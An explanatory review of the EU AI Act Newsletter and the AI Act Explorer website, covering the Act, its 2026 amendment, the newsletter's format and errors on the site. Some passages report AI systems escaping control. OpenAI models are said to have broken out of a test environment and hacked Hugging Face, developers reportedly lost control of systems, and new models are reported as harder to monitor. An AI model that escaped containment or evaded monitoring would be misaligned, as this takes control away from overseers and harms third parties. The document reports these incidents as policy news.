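# The EU AI Act Newsletter and the AI Act Explorer website as ways to follow EU AI policy

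## The law they follow and the people behind them

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a free email newsletter about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher from Estonia, writes it about every two weeks for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies and also lobbies on this law. FLI also runs a companion website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, where readers can browse the text of the Act, use a questionnaire to find out which duties their company has, and read guides. Both are hard to follow without some knowledge of the Act, which is long, applies in stages and has changed since it came into force.

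### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It has 113 articles in thirteen chapters, plus annexes. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market, and some fall on deployers, the organisations that use one. How strict those duties are depends mainly on what the system is for, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk.

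The highest risk level covers practices that the Act bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases.

The next category is high-risk systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or it may be used in one of the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, for example to sort job applicants' CVs, score exams or examine visa applications. Before selling such a system, a provider will have to assess its risks, check the quality of the data behind it, make sure it keeps logs, document how it works and provide for human oversight.

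Below that, the Act requires only transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a visible label. All other AI systems, which the Commission estimates are the vast majority of those in use in the EU, get no new rules. Common examples are spam filters and AI in video games.

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, do not fit this scheme because they have no single use to sort them by, so the Act covers them in a separate chapter. All providers of these models have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

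The newsletter covers many institutions. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt them. For the AI Act, that stage is mostly over and enforcement has begun. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. *Artificial intelligence act*, by the Council of the EU, lists three bodies that advise them: a board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum for outside interests. In October 2026, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the head of the scientific panel had briefed the Commission on recent incidents in which developers lost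 control of AI systems, and that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A text that keeps moving

The law's main dates span more than seven years, according to the Council, the Commission and *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its negotiating position |
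| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement after three days of talks |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on staff AI literacy begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules begin to apply; the AI Office can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
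| 2 December 2026 | The ban added in 2026 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin to apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin to apply to AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The Act's contents changed along with its dates. The chapter on general-purpose models, now the part of the Act that matters most to the large AI companies, was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported that France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed bringing "general purpose AI systems" into the draft, a change FLI had sought since the first version. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (Future of Life Institute, 2022) reported that by December the Council had kept the idea but deferred the detail to implementing acts, which are rules the Commission adopts later. The Council had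 also narrowed the definition of an AI system and extended the social scoring ban to private companies. The final law regulates general-purpose models directly in its own text, so the 2021 draft and articles about it are out of date.

The Act continued to change after it was adopted. In July 2025, Uuk noted that a Commission spokesperson had promised "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". By mid-November the newsletter reported that the Commission would probably propose delaying key parts of the Act by a year, and on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. This led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once.

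The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the high-risk rules, most of which were originally due on 2 August 2026, to the two later dates in the table. According to the amendment, the rules were delayed because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, the amendment also lets it keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same.

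The amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers providers who build a system for that purpose, and providers whose system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The amendment also gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It eases other requirements. Companies somewhat above the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business get some of the relief that smaller ones already had, and the duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy is now a duty to take measures that support it.

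The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), compared the final text with what each institution had wanted. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to drop the literacy duty for companies altogether, and to give the makers of existing generative AI systems until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial. Parliament preferred November 2026 for the marking deadline, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026, a date none of the three institutions had asked for. The ban on sexual deepfakes was not in the Commission's proposal. These changes are a good reason to follow a law continuously, since someone who read only the proposal in November 2025 would have been wrong on every one of these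 points by the following summer.

Official summaries can also contain errors. The Parliament's research service, in its briefing of 21 October 2026, says the amendment was adopted on 29 May 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June, the date on its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The error is harmless, but it is a reason to check any secondary account of this law, including FLI's, against the legal text.

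Many of the Act's articles state a goal and leave the detail to other documents, so the text alone leaves out much of what a company needs to know. Some of these documents are guidelines, in which the Commission explains how it reads the law. It has issued guidelines on the banned practices, on what counts as an AI system, on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models and on transparency. The amendment obliges the Commission to publish further guidance for makers of AI-equipped products by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale a month later. The detailed AI requirements for machinery will move from the AI Act to rules under a separate regulation on machines.

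Harmonised standards matter more, at least in law. These are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume it complies. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament's researchers found that the rest were still in development.

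The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and delivered in July 2025. The code gives practical guidance on transparency, copyright and safety, but signing it does not bring the presumption of conformity that a standard would. A second voluntary code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. This material appears on different websites with little warning, so a newcomer who searches only for "the AI Act" could easily miss most of it.

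### FLI, Uuk and the start of the project

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is more than ten years old and works on much besides EU policy. *About us*, an early page on the AI Act website, describes FLI as an independent non-profit that tries to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies" through grants, public education and policy work. It lists two priorities in Europe, the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons. It also gives FLI's number in the EU transparency register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. The contacts it listed were Uuk and Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who was by then FLI's director of policy.

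In The Creative Process interview *AI & The Future of Life with RISTO UUK*, Uuk recalled dropping out of a business degree and working as a personal trainer for more than five years. He left because he doubted he was making much difference, reasoning that his clients would otherwise have found another trainer. He tried working on animal welfare, global poverty and climate change, then became a science editor at Estonian Public Broadcasting, where he began to cover AI. After a research project on how AI policy gets made, he went back to university to study philosophy and economics.

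His later career is more conventional for the field. He has a master's in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics and has researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission. According to *Risto Uuk*, his contributor profile at Tech Policy Press, he worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind on a World Economic Forum project about good economic futures with AI. He is a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he studies how to assess and reduce the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

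Risto Uuk has risen from policy researcher to Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). His current FLI staff biography, *Risto Uuk*, also lists a seat on the Estonian government's AI advisory board and a forthcoming book, *The AI Endgame*. It credits him with helping to shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, so he has both first-hand knowledge of that part of the law and a stake in it.

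The website came first. Uuk put up its opening post, *The AI Act* (2021), on 27 August 2021, four months after the Commission proposed the law. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already taken a side in the debate. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August, and Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, mentioned ten recommendations for changing the draft. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, announced the "dedicated website we recently launched" and linked to it directly after linking to the position paper. FLI therefore developed the site while it was lobbying, though the site's stated purpose was to provide news and analysis of the proposed law.

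Looking back after four years, Uuk said in a 2025 Creative Process interview that a lot of misinformation surrounded the Act and that FLI had set up the website and the newsletter to inform as many people as possible. This motive is compatible with the earlier one, since an organisation that wants to change a law also has reason to want people to understand it. There was a gap to fill, as the Commission did not open its own AI Act help desk and information platform until the autumn of 2025.

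The newsletter was running by the spring of 2022, when *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) described a parliamentary hearing on the draft and invited readers to sign up. It had reached issue 19 by December of that year, when the Council settled its position. The hundredth issue of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) came out on 20 April 2026, in the last weeks of negotiations over the amendment, and issue 115 followed on 24 November.

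## What an issue of the newsletter contains

An issue consists of one-paragraph summaries of recent publications by institutions, journalists and researchers. Uuk sorts them under two main headings. "Developments" comes first and mainly covers official acts, while "Analyses" covers journalism, open letters, research and opinion. He adds hardly any comment of his own, so an issue's usefulness depends on which documents he picks and how well he condenses them.

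### Issue 115, item by item

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November 2026, opens with reports on two committee meetings. The first report covers the Act's advisory forum, which met in Brussels on 16 November and elected two co-chairs for the next two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members also heard about the AI Office's enforcement work and discussed whether to start advising on AI companions or AI agents.

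The AI Board, which represents the member states, met two days later. Its members compared their experience with AI literacy, market surveillance and the banned practices, and endorsed rules that give the Board an elected chair. Ireland chaired this meeting because it holds the Council's presidency, and the new rules apply from the next meeting, expected in early March. General newspapers have little reason to cover such meetings, but reports of them are useful to people who deal with these bodies. For example, a charity that wants the forum to take up AI companions now knows whom to write to.

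The third item covers a draft template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. Under Article 27 of the Act, some organisations that deploy these systems will have to make this assessment before they start using them. The AI Office drafted the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Once it is final, deployers must use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance. Uuk gives three dates: 4 December for deployers who want to volunteer as testers, 15 January 2027 for comments, and 2 December 2027 for the start of the duty.

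"Analyses" begins with a Financial Times report by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that Donald Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make one easier to reach. Next is an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every step the Act allows, up to taking models off the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what AI companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used.

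The item after the letter is a story by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where the EU was affected and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Henning's story is about an official act, so it could also have gone under "Developments". That section also includes less official material: in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), both items are POLITICO stories, one of them about a politician's complaints on a podcast. Similarly, in August 2025, before the newsletter adopted its present headings, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* put a POLITICO report about Germany's digital ministry in the section for legislative news. Readers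 can judge how official an item is from its first line, where Uuk names the source.

### From source to summary

Nearly every item now opens with a bold headline, followed by the people or institution behind the document and a verb such as "report" or "urge" that links to the original. The rest is a single paragraph, about 150 words long in issue 115. Uuk is careful to attribute opinions. For instance, he uses "they argue" to introduce the open letter's view that there has been a "seismic shift" in systemic risk this year.

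Uuk's item on the Article 27 template keeps the European Commission's headline word for word but gives much more detail than the one-sentence description there. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* states in that description that the template is for a questionnaire that will help "certain deployers" with their duties under Article 27. Uuk specifies that the systems in question are those in Annex III, explains when deployers must update an assessment, and mentions a plan to turn the template into an automated tool on the Commission's information platform.

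Uuk never calls the template a questionnaire, though, so his readers don't learn that it consists of questions to answer. He also repeats the phrase "certain deployers" without explaining it, although this part matters most to a company or public body because it decides whether the item concerns them. He mentions that a draft explanatory notice clarifies who is covered, but readers have to open the notice or Article 27 to find out. The Commission's page also has a menu of other EU languages, from Bulgarian to Maltese, which may help readers who find legal English difficult.

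The summary works well as an alert because it gives the right people the news, the deadline for reacting and the link. Someone filling in the form would need the original.

### From negotiation to enforcement

Early issues served a different purpose because the law was still a draft. Issue 19 covered the two weeks to 12 December 2022 and had two items under "Legislative Process" and six under "Analyses". The first legislative item was about the Council's negotiating position. In the second, the Future of Life Institute reported that the Commission had published a draft request for technical standards to support the Act, on matters such as risk management, data governance and human oversight.

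Several of the six analyses came from organisations that wanted to change the text. Access Now, a digital rights group, had circulated a joint statement asking for a ban on predictive systems used to stop migrants and for a longer list of high-risk uses in migration. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the draft already covered too much. It warned that smartphones and boats could count as high-risk because of built-in AI that had nothing to do with safety, and proposed edits to Article 6. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted an independent AI Office with its own money and staff in place of the planned AI Board, and the EU eventually created both an AI Office and an AI Board.

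The other three were more informative than argumentative. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, summed up an event on general-purpose AI, where speakers thought the Act's product-safety model suited such AI poorly. The EU and the United States had published a joint roadmap on shared terms and measurement tools. Holistic AI, a company that helps others comply with AI rules, had written an overview of the penalties, which in the draft Act were up to €30 million or 6% of turnover for using a banned system.

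In 2022, a reader of these items could still hope to influence an article of the Act. By November 2026, the opportunities to contribute are smaller and more technical, such as commenting on a template or volunteering to test one. The main news is what the AI Office asks of companies and how they respond.

The newsletter kept its old heading "Legislative Process" long after the legislative process had ended. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* used it for a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help the AI Office assess risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. The heading became accurate again for a while with the 2026 amendment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that Parliament had adopted its position on the amendment by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* relayed POLITICO's report that talks between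 Parliament and the member states had broken down, mainly over machinery and medical devices.

By August, the "Legislative Process" heading again fit its contents poorly. The first item under it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) is about enforcement and involves no legislature. It describes a meeting between the AI Office and companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. They discussed, among other things, "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a company consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors had begun to do so. The AI Office said companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards.

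Uuk last used the old heading in issue 110, on 8 September 2026, and replaced it with "Developments" in issue 111, on 23 September. The publication's name changed around the same time, from *The EU AI Act Newsletter* to *The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast*, although individual issues still carry the old title. The new heading hardly changed the kind of material Uuk selects, which had already shifted with the law.

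### Schedule and audio

FLI calls the newsletter biweekly, and on average it has published an issue about every 15 days, with 96 issues in the 1,443 days from the end of the period covered by issue 19 to the publication of issue 115. The longest gap between Uuk's issues was 19 days in the second half of 2025 and 21 days in the second half of 2026, between 20 October and 10 November. Uuk also publishes in August, which is unusual in Brussels.

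The narration service TYPE III AUDIO also produces a recording of each recent issue, about nine minutes long, which people can play on the issue's page or in a podcast app. Uuk's listing on Apple Podcasts includes narrations from the spring of 2025, and the feed held 64 episodes by the end of November 2026.

Each episode has a timed outline, which roughly shows how the balance between the two sections changes with events. In issue 110, the official part took little more than a minute. In issue 113, which followed a special meeting about developers losing control of AI systems, it took five and a half minutes, and the analyses took less than three. Issue 108 also had a section on jobs. The July and August outlines list "Discussion about this post" and "Ready for more?" as chapters, apparently because the narration picked up text from the web page by accident. These entries do not appear from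 September onwards.

The recording suits people who want to keep up while commuting. It is less useful for checking claims, since the links are in the written version.

Uuk also has an interview series, *The EU AI Act Conversations*, whose guests have included Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office. The interviews fill a gap in the newsletter, where officials appear only through press releases and other people's reporting. Subscribers to the narrations may not get the interviews in the same feed, since its ten episodes from July to November 2026 are all readings of ordinary issues.

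### Limits of the format

A fortnightly schedule is too slow for some short deadlines. The call for volunteers to test the Article 27 template closed ten days after issue 115 came out, so a subscriber who left the email unread until the next issue would have missed it. Some calls could even open and close between issues. If issues appear every 15 days, the chance of this is about one in three for a call that stays open for ten days. Subscribers are less likely to miss longer consultations. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, for example, announced one on the classification of high-risk systems that ran until 23 June 2026.

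News can be just as late. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Issue 109 came out the same day without the requests among its headline topics. Uuk led with them in issue 110, fifteen days after the Office had sent them. He was summarising a report by Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, so he may not have caused all of the delay. Mätzler's own article, written for privacy professionals, appeared only in December. Even so, a company's lawyer who needs such news within a day or two has to follow the Commission's announcements and the daily press directly.

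Paywalls are a more awkward problem. Both "Developments" in issue 112 link to POLITICO Pro, an expensive subscription service for people who work in policy. Uuk's summaries give most readers the gist of reporting they would otherwise never see, but those readers cannot open the articles to check what he left out or whether he got the emphasis right. Sometimes they can check the original remarks instead. In the second item, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticises the Commission's enforcement of the Act as "not on the level" he would like. Uuk mentions that Voss was speaking on the *Brussels Playbook Week Ender* podcast, so readers can look for the recording. The first item is about a conference speech, which readers could check only if somebody had published it.

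The newsletter can also repeat its sources' mistakes. In issue 77, the Future of Life Institute repeated figures that Euronews had got from the Commission on how many bodies each country had named to protect fundamental rights under the Act. The figure for Spain was 22, but a reader commented that the Spanish government's own list, which might be out of date, had 12. Checking the figure required a document that neither the newsletter nor the news story had provided. Readers' comments aren't a reliable way to catch errors, though, and one under issue 103 is a long advertisement for a company's safety hardware.

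The uniform length of the summaries is also a drawback. Issue 112 gives about as much space to a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews as to a blog post titled "Could AI kill us all?". Both may belong in the newsletter, but they are very different kinds of evidence, and the layout doesn't distinguish them. It doesn't set apart items about FLI's own work either. Issue 103 summarises a guide from FLI's website alongside an article from the legal publication Lawfare, although it names FLI as the source.

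Newcomers will have most trouble with the background knowledge needed to follow the summaries. One item in issue 112 is about how to divide responsibility for ChatGPT between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine". Uuk spells out DSA but doesn't explain that it is the EU's law on online platforms, or that the designation brings extra duties, so a beginner could easily stop reading there.

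Sometimes a reader needs to know the law to notice that two items bear on the same question. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The item on Voss in issue 112 mentions that the AI Act requires companies to take measures against losing control of their models, which suggests that OpenAI broke the law. The New York Times item further down describes the breach as legally unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Both items may be correct, and how they fit together depends on how far the exemption reaches. Uuk does not connect them, and a reader who stopped after the first would get too simple a picture.

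Issue 112 has links to FLI's website below the last summary. The first is to the AI Act Explorer, where readers can look up the Act's articles.

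## How the website presents the law

The AI Act Explorer gives every article, annex and recital of the law its own short, linked page, whereas the official publication is one long document. Readers can find pages through a search or a table of contents, so a subscriber who sees "Article 27" in the newsletter can go straight to that article. FLI has also added a questionnaire for companies, a timeline and about two dozen guides to the website.

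Despite its address, artificialintelligenceact.eu is not an EU website. Any organisation based in the EU can register a name ending in .eu, while the EU institutions use addresses ending in europa.eu. *The AI Act Explorer*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has a notice at the foot of the page that the tool "is not associated with the European Union". Confusion is still likely, because the Commission now has its own "AI Act Explorer" and "Compliance Checker", both introduced after FLI's.

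### The Explorer and its sources

The recitals are a good reason to read the Act this way. All 180 come before Article 1, and they often explain what an article means in practice. Article 27, for example, covers private companies that provide "public services" without listing those services, and Recital 96 gives examples, including education, healthcare and housing. The official text has no index matching recitals to articles. Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament as an adviser to Axel Voss, drew up a matrix that pairs them, and FLI credits it among the resources behind its tools.

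The Explorer also has short article summaries, which FLI describes as AI-generated. They come from Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation around the world. The summaries can help readers choose which articles to read in full, but they are a poor basis for decisions because they can easily omit exceptions and cross-references, which often determine who has a duty under this law.

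The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded in a public changelog how it kept up with the drafts in 2024. On 15 February it corrected Recital 8a after Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a specialist in AI law, explained the error. On 26 February it added nine missing recitals and eleven missing articles, including Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. Parliament adopted a renumbered text on 13 March, so FLI renamed and reordered the whole Explorer on 11 April and repaired the internal links five days later. On 2 May it replaced all the content with Parliament's corrected version of 19 April and told readers that the content was "unlikely to change any further". The last entry, for 24 July, records the switch to the version published twelve days earlier in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

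On 27 August 2026 the page still described the Act as having "12 main titles", a leftover from the drafts. The final law has thirteen chapters and no titles.

In the spring of 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a test version of a rebuilt Explorer at a temporary address. By late August it offered the Act in all 24 official EU languages, and readers could compare languages side by side. Every language version of an EU law has equal legal force, so a lawyer who finds a phrase ambiguous in English can check whether the French or German is clearer. Readers can also open a cross-reference in a side panel without losing their place, and share a link to a single paragraph.

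The rebuilt version includes the code of practice for general-purpose models and material on the scientific panel, as well as the Act itself. FLI had also announced a chatbot to answer questions, but in August it was still "coming soon".

### What the Compliance Checker can and cannot decide

People who don't know which articles concern them can start with the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, a questionnaire they fill in separately for each AI system. The first question is whether the product is an "AI system". The form quotes the Act's definition, which is roughly a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

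The user also has to choose a role, such as provider, deployer, importer, distributor or product manufacturer. Questions about high-risk uses come early because the answers can change that role. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider and takes on the heavier duties. Other questions cover the banned practices, general-purpose models, and exemptions such as personal use. Deployers of high-risk systems get a question about the fundamental rights impact assessment.

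At the end, the user gets a list of the duties that follow from these answers and can request a copy by email. The Future of Life Institute says it stores the answers only if the user requests this copy. It also offers the whole form as a PDF flowchart, which is probably better for anyone who wants to understand the logic and has no particular system in mind.

The result depends on the user getting the first few answers right, and those are often the hardest. The American law firm ZwillGen tested the Commission's similar tool and reported in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) that users had to identify their own role and know whether they had a general-purpose model or a system built on one. The firm said its clients needed the most help with these questions. The Commission's tool also split the definition of an AI system into five boxes, and apparently treated a system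 as covered only if the user ticked all five. A cautious company and an optimistic one could therefore get opposite results for the same software. FLI's form has the same weakness, because it also leaves users to apply the definition and choose a role.

In its answers to common questions, FLI cites a study by the German initiative appliedAI of 106 AI systems used in business. appliedAI rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but the risk level of the other 40% was unclear. A questionnaire can't settle those cases either, and FLI recommends professional legal advice.

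The Checker has had faults, which FLI lists openly. Until 15 April 2025 it left out the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since 2 February, and had no question about the Article 27 assessment. Until 16 April it listed providers' duties for authorised representatives, who act in the EU for foreign providers. Until July 2025 it showed importers and distributors a list of duties even if their system was not high-risk. Anyone who used the Checker before then should run it again.

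As of 26 August 2026, the latest entry in the Checker's changelog was from July 2025, so FLI had recorded no update for the 2026 amendment.

The answers to common questions below the form were worse. They gave the maximum fine for a banned practice as €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which was Parliament's negotiating position. The final figure is €35 million or 7%. They also referred small businesses to Article 55 for support measures. In the final numbering, those measures are in Article 62, and Article 55 contains the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

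### The timeline, national pages and guides

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementation Timeline* lists when parts of the Act begin to apply, and a separate historic timeline covers how the law came about.

Each member state names its own supervisory authorities, so a company that sells in several countries has to find out who is responsible in each. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists these authorities on one page, along with what it knows about national plans. The page also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU but may adopt the Act through their agreement with the EU. FLI calls the page a work in progress, asks readers for information, and says it was last updated on 17 June 2026. The Commission has a similar directory, but ZwillGen found its coverage uneven.

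Some guides are introductory, such as a ten-minute summary of the Act and explanations of the AI Office, the scientific panel and the advisory forum. These supply much of the background that the newsletter leaves out. Others are for particular readers, including small businesses, recruitment agencies, whistleblowers and developers of AI for therapy. FLI also publishes guest posts. For example, five compliance professionals drew on their work with businesses to write the guide on what happens when a company modifies an AI system.

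FLI marks some old pages as outdated, but not systematically. Its guide to who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model, which relied on preliminary guidelines from April 2025, now opens with a warning and a link to newer material. But in late August 2026, FLI's introduction to its overview of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision, still gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline for every member state to have one. The European Parliament's research service lists the amended deadline, 2 August 2027.

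Other outdated wording on the website is only untidy. In July 2026, the sign-up box below Uuk's opening post still offered news of the "proposed" Act, almost two years after it became law. The Future of Life Institute's "About us" page used the same word in May.

### Looking up Article 27

An out-of-date text does the most harm when a reader needs to check a date. Suppose a city council plans to use AI to decide who qualifies for housing benefit. An official there reads about the draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments in issue 115 and wants to confirm the starting date, which Uuk gives as 2 December 2027.

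The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* identifies the "certain deployers" mentioned in the newsletter. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must make the assessment for any high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other companies must do so only for judging people's creditworthiness and for pricing life or health insurance (points 5(b) and 5(c) of the annex). The duty therefore applies to the council. But on 2 October 2026 the page gave no starting date, because the Act lists its dates together in Article 113.

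To use Article 113, the official has to know where Article 27 sits in the law. It is in Section 3 of Chapter III and concerns the systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", meaning those in Annex III. None of the exceptions in the 2024 version of Article 113 covers Article 27, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. The amended version sets a separate date of 2 December 2027 for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III as they apply to Annex III systems. An official who starts from the older text will therefore get a date sixteen months too early, even if they follow every step correctly.

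On 27 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still said that the Explorer used the Official Journal version of 13 June 2024. An official who relied on that version would have concluded that the duty had already begun. By 2 October, FLI's *Article 113* had the amended dates, so an official who looked up the duty there would have found the correct start date.

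In October, the Article 113 page could still mislead beginners. A line near the top gives the "comes into force" date as 1 August 2024, but the duties start only on the later dates listed further down.

The Article 27 page had a more serious problem. Paragraphs 4 and 5 each appeared in two wordings, one straight after the other, with no label in the text showing which was current. Paragraph 4 is for organisations that have already assessed the same system under data protection law. Under the first wording, they may refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the new one. Under the second, the new assessment "shall complement" the earlier one. The second is the 2024 wording, which also appears in a copy of the European Commission's *Article 27* from May 2026, before the amendment. FLI seems to have added the new wording without removing the old. The council would need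 to know which applies, since it affects how much existing work it can reuse.

The October pages also had pop-up definitions, which save beginners from looking up many terms in Article 3. Some of these definitions, such as the one for personal data, come from other EU laws. The matching looks automatic and can bring up the wrong definition. For example, within the definition of personal data, the word "subject" in "data subject" brings up the definition of a person who takes part in real-world tests of AI.

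If the council relied on the old date for Article 27, it would only prepare too early. But a company that relied on the 2024 text would miss the new ban on sexual deepfakes.

### Other places to read the law

Readers can settle any doubt about the law on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. It has the 2024 Act, the 2026 amendment and a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* copies Article 113 word for word from that consolidated text. Only the versions in the Official Journal have legal force, and the EU provides consolidated texts for convenience. Consolidated texts usually leave out the recitals, so a reader who wants the explanations in them still needs the original Act or one of the Explorers.

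The Commission's AI Act Service Desk is the closest official equivalent to FLI's site. Its Single Information Platform has an Explorer, a Compliance Checker, a timeline and a library of guidelines and templates. Users can also send the Service Desk questions about their own case. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, recommends the platform as an up-to-date source and describes the Checker as a tool for an initial assessment.

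ZwillGen liked the official Explorer's one-paragraph summaries and lists of relevant recitals. It thought some unofficial explorers, which it did not name, were more convenient because they attached recitals to individual paragraphs, turned mentions of an annex into links and showed the text around each search result. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* was still in beta on 25 August 2026 and available only in English. However, the official site's dates were more up to date than those on FLI's older Explorer that month, because the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* already reflected the amendment.

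Lawyers and academics have also made amended texts. *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)*, by Michael Veale, has the changes written in. Veale, who researches technology law at University College London, made it because he finds amended EU law "really hard to read" and the EU slow to produce combined versions, if it produces them at all. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows additions in green and deletions in red, which suits people who learned the 2024 version and want to see what has changed. It was last updated on 30 July, three days after the amendment took effect. Both texts are unofficial, so anyone relying on a passage should compare it with EUR-Lex.

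## Who reads and recommends them, and how far to rely on them

The newsletter has a large audience for a publication about a single law. It has over 45,000 subscribers, according to Uuk's biography at Tech Policy Press, a news site on technology policy. The biography is undated but gives a job title he held in July 2025, so the figure may be out of date.

The website reaches more people than the newsletter. In August 2026 FLI put the site's audience at more than 150,000 users a month. In October Uuk told subscribers that over 60,000 professionals used its most popular resources every week. The two figures are compatible if a typical user visits in one or two weeks of the month.

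All three numbers come from Uuk or FLI and aren't broken down by job or country, so they can't support a claim that the site is the main resource for EU policymakers. Policymakers can only be a small part of the audience, because there are so few of them. The AI Office's safety unit, for example, has about 40 people, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarised in issue 112. FLI's questionnaire and small-business guide suggest that it expects many users to come from companies. Some users probably find the site by chance, since Uuk's biography describes it as one of the top results in a search for the AI Act.

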